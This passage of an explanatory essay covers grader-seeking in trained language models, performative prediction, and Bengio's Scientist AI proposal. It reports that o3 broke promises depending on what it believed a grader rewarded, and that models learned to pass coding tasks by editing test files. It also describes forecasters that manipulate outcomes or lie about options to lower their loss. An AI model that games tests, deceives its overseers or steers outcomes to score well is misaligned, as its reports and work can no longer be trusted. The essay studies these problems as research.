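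The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

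| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. If it had followed its developers' wishes, the 87% and the 9% would have been reversed. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would have produced similar rates in both columns. A scenario about falsifying reports gave the same pattern.

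Training that rewarded cheating strengthened this tendency. The safety organization Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned editing test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

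These results are evidence against extending Turner's conclusion to language models trained on many tasks, a case the essay left open. They are consistent with the claim that reward works by strengthening computations, although in these models it apparently strengthened computations about the grader.

The evidence is limited to one training run, before safety training, and comes mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

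The late version also did not quite pursue its loss. A grader's verdict contributes to the reward, which determines how the parameters change, but the model followed its beliefs about the grader even in tests where no training took place. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid modification, as in Hubinger's deceptive case. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between the two. These motives would lead to different behavior if the model believed that a grader was still scoring its work but that the scores could no longer affect it. Only a model that valued approval for its own sake would then have a reason to keep seeking it.

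## Predictions that affect their own outcomes

Haussler assumed that an outcome depends on the instance and not on the learner's action. A diagnosis doesn't change which disease a patient has, and a small bet doesn't change which horse wins. Under this assumption, the expected loss of action a for instance x is

Σ_y P(y | x) · l(y, a)

When the expected loss is computed with P(y | x), the action affects the loss but not the probabilities. A loss minimizer can then lower its expected loss only by choosing an action that better fits what will happen anyway, so it has nothing to gain by influencing the world. If the action can affect the outcome, P(y | x) becomes P(y | x, a), and the minimizer can also lower its expected loss by making the outcome easier to predict.

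Many forecasts affect what they forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. They give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it considers the applicant likely to default. The higher rate then makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change which roads people take, and forecasts of share prices change what people buy.

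### Stable forecasts and low-loss forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. Some readers act on the forecast, so the true probability of a run is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

The expected squared loss is then

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the run is, and it is largest when the true probability is 1/2. The newspaper can reduce both terms here, but it could reduce only the first if f were constant.

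Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a model whose use changes the data. Using a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution.

- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ*), the data that θ* produces.

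With a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is one that remains true after publication, so p = f(p). For the bank, that gives p = 1/3.

| Published forecast | True probability of a run | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0, although one bank in ten would then suffer a run that the newspaper had ruled out. Even announcing that a run is certain has a lower expected loss than the accurate forecast. Log loss gives a similar result. A forecast of 0 has infinite log loss if a run occurs, so the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 4%, which makes the true probability about 13%. Its expected log loss is 0.45, compared with 0.64 for the stable forecast.

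In this example the false forecast also happens to be good for depositors. A forecast can lower the squared loss by making the outcome more predictable, whether or not that outcome is a run. If the true probability of a run were 0.2 + 0.7p, the forecast with the lowest squared loss would be 1, which makes a run 90% likely, while the stable forecast would be 2/3.

An accurate forecast can still be harmful. A run is more than three times as likely when the newspaper publishes 1/3 as when it publishes 0, yet the newspaper's record would be perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

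### Which forecast training finds

Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If the newspaper starts by publishing a forecast of 0%, it observes runs at 10% of banks and changes its forecast to 10%. The rate then rises to 17%, and the next three forecasts are 17%, 21.9% and 25.3%. Each round reduces the forecast's distance from 1/3 by 30%. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. They prove that it converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the model's influence on the data is weak enough.

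Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. If forecasting a traffic jam with probability p diverts so many drivers that the true probability becomes 1 − p, a forecast of 20% leads to jams 80% of the time. The retrained model then forecasts 80%, which leads to jams 20% of the time, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

Retraining doesn't find the low-loss forecast because it treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. The full derivative of the newspaper's expected squared loss is

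2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

Gradient descent on recorded outcomes uses only the first term, which is zero at p = 1/3. The second term, the effect of influencing the outcome, is about 0.23 there, so a lower forecast would reduce the loss.

Ignoring a forecast's influence on the outcome can lead to higher loss. If a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.15 + 0.7p, retraining settles at 1/2, the forecast with the highest expected loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases like this and concludes that reliable prediction requires looking beyond stability. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves induce. That aim is reasonable for a lender who wants few surprises, but for someone who wants honest information, it would mean rewarding a forecaster for manipulating the outcome.

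A training setup can find the low-loss forecast without anyone calculating the second term. Suppose the newspaper tries several versions of its forecaster in different cities for a year and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It would keep the version that always publishes 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if influencing the data would improve a learner's performance but the learner would not learn to do so, however long it trained.

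In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of 0. If its prediction for the first number exceeded 0.5, the second stopped varying at the next step. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected squared loss at the current step. Predicting just above 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to that loss but makes the second easier to predict at the next step. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent almost always kept their predictions near 0.

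The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning settings. It trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present accuracy to make later predictions easier, even though the loss function had not changed. Learners that happened to make their own later predictions easier had a lower loss when they were compared, so the method copied them.

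A second test used reinforcement learning. In each round an agent either cooperated and lost half a point, or defected. It also received a point if it had cooperated in the previous round. The algorithm counted only the current round's reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. It did so with plain training, but under population-based training it often cooperated.

Even without selection among learners, Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so in rounds where it cooperated, it usually also collected the point for having cooperated before. This made its estimate of the reward for cooperating too high. An algorithm that counts only immediate reward can therefore still learn to influence the future, through a correlation in its data.

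As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This brought both tests back close to normal. It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where reading an article increased a user's interest in similar ones and dissatisfied users left. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how much real recommenders change their users. But it does show that whether training will exploit influence depends on how engineers choose among trained models as well as on the loss function.

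### Can a better scoring rule keep forecasts honest?

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if a forecast cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied a forecaster that knows how its forecast will affect the outcome and picks the forecast with the best expected score. They were interested in proposals for an "oracle" AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

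They prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some f, even when there is exactly one stable forecast and the forecast's influence is weak. Such failures are also typical, and for squared loss the derivative above shows why. At a stable forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the first term is zero, so the forecast can have the lowest loss only if the second term is zero too. This requires the forecast either to have no influence at that point or to be exactly 1/2. If f varies smoothly and at random, this has probability zero.

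However, for squared loss with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from 1/2. For the bank, this limit is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the actual error is 0.1. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated influences, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

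With only two outcomes, a designer who knows the influence's maximum strength can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. But the rule must penalize the same small mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

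An honest forecaster also has a choice when several forecasts are stable. In one version of the bank example by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of failure would each be accurate if published. Their expected squared losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster who chose among them by squared loss would reject 60% but have no preference between 10%, where the bank will probably survive, and 90%, where it will probably fail. Retraining stays at 60% if it starts there, but otherwise ends at 10% from a lower start and 90% from a higher one.

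A forecaster who maximizes the score selects an outcome because it is predictable, while the result of retraining depends on where the process began. Oesterheld and colleagues consider retraining safer because nothing is optimizing the choice of outcome. They find that repeated gradient descent and prediction markets with many small traders also lead to stable or nearly stable forecasts.

A related problem arises when someone asks for forecasts of several options and then picks the best. Suppose plan A would succeed half the time and plan B 10% of the time. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports that A is certain to fail, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected loss is 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried.

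Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker who relies on one forecaster in this way cannot always get the best action. Later researchers showed that choosing at random, with every option having some chance of being picked, makes honest answers possible, but the decision maker must sometimes knowingly take a bad option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the impossibility result by using several forecasters who compete for a fixed total score.

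### Next-word prediction and reinforcement learning

When a language model trains to predict text, Haussler's assumption holds within each training run. Every word comes from the document, whatever the model predicts, so the model can't make later words easier to predict.

Suppose developers let the model continue each document itself and scored it by the log loss of its own words. The model could bring its loss almost to zero by repeating one word forever. This strategy doesn't help when the model is trained on fixed text, because the model has to predict what the author wrote.

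The assumption holds less well across successive models. People publish text written with a language model, and developers may include it in the data for the next one. As in the newspaper's retraining, each model then fits data that earlier models helped to produce. But a model still isn't rewarded for having made the data easier to predict unless developers also use the results to select which models to keep.

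In reinforcement learning on a task with several steps, actions are supposed to change what happens next. The situation at step t + 1 has the distribution

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

and training raises the expected sum of the rewards r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. If a coding agent first installs a missing library and much later passes a test, an algorithm such as REINFORCE uses the final reward to strengthen the earlier decision to install the library. It would also strengthen a decision to replace the test with an easier one. Both actions work by changing the agent's later circumstances.

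Krueger and colleagues note that designers usually want such influence in reinforcement learning but assume it is absent in ordinary prediction. Perdomo and colleagues add that any performative prediction problem can be restated as reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training therefore differ in whether an output's influence can enter the calculation that changes the parameters.

Unlike prediction of fixed text, reinforcement learning rewards a network for selecting outputs for their effects. But a network does not necessarily learn to pursue what training rewards.

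### Bengio's predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a design for a very capable AI without this reward. One part generates theories that could explain a set of observations, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. For a given set of theories and their weights, each question has one correct probability, so the system should have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

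The 2025 proposal defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. A classifier trained on log loss has no such preference, but a classifier that artificially gives one class twice the weight does. By this standard, the earlier network, which was trained with tenfold weight on faulty machines, would be goal-directed, although the weight reflects only the operator's costs. The proposal also applies the definition to chatbots, which it fits better because their training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them.

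*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which keeps influence out of the objective in four ways.

1. The training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". The predictor has to explain why people wrote what they did instead of continuing their text, so it should learn about human goals without imitating them.
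2. The objective measures only the distance from the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset.
3. Nothing in training may reward or select a predictor for the consequences of using it. This covers the choice between saved versions as well as the loss, which rules out the kind of selection that changed behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Observations made after release can enter only the dataset for a later predictor.
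4. Separate software decides which answers to release. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. For the bank, the software would look for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's probability. The solution is 1/3. If 10%, 60% and 90% were all solutions, the software would choose by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the lowest risk of harm. The choice that a scoring rule would make for the sake of predictability thus becomes an explicit decision. The bank's depositors would still react to the forecast, since the design removes the incentive to influence them but not the influence.

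Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical condition for the third requirement. Roughly, if two futures are equally probable beforehand and otherwise interchangeable, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where each forecast affects the odds of the next move. A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the marker towards position 5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition excludes many kinds of steering but not all.

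One objection is that a network might become an agent even if nothing rewards it for doing so. For example, training could produce one of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described. A comment on LessWrong's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful predictor will form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could act like persistent goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts the same alignment failures as in agentic AI.

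The formal reply from Bengio and colleagues is a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, and the predictor has to misjudge every turn as safe. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

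Bengio and colleagues say this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because one flaw could cause all the errors. If 1% of predictors failed to recognize a certain kind of manipulation, the probability would be 1%. The bound depends on C and R, which nobody can compute in practice. Sampling untrained networks wouldn't help much to estimate them, since almost none have a low loss. Because training doesn't reward steering, there is good reason to expect C to be smaller than under reinforcement learning, but this isn't enough to calculate C.

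Another objection is that people could use the predictor to build an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carry out the answers. The user and the predictor together would select actions for their effects, even if the predictor alone did not. Their proposal relies on the safety check to block dangerous uses, and its guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the predictor.

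As of 2026 the design is mostly a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues give no algorithm for converting ordinary text into their two kinds of statement, and they leave experiments on their main assumptions to future work. Except in preliminary experiments, they also don't want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that critics doubt the method would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late, because the leading companies are moving fast and spending heavily.

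Others see a narrower use for it. In *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor is one layer of a larger system and might estimate the consequences of installing a software patch before an AI agent is allowed to install it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, also presents monitoring other AI systems as a main application. LawZero is also working on agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's podcast, that similar mathematics could be used to train an agent with the same kind of guarantee. Such an agent would have to choose actions for their effects, so the guarantee could not depend on keeping those effects out of the objective.
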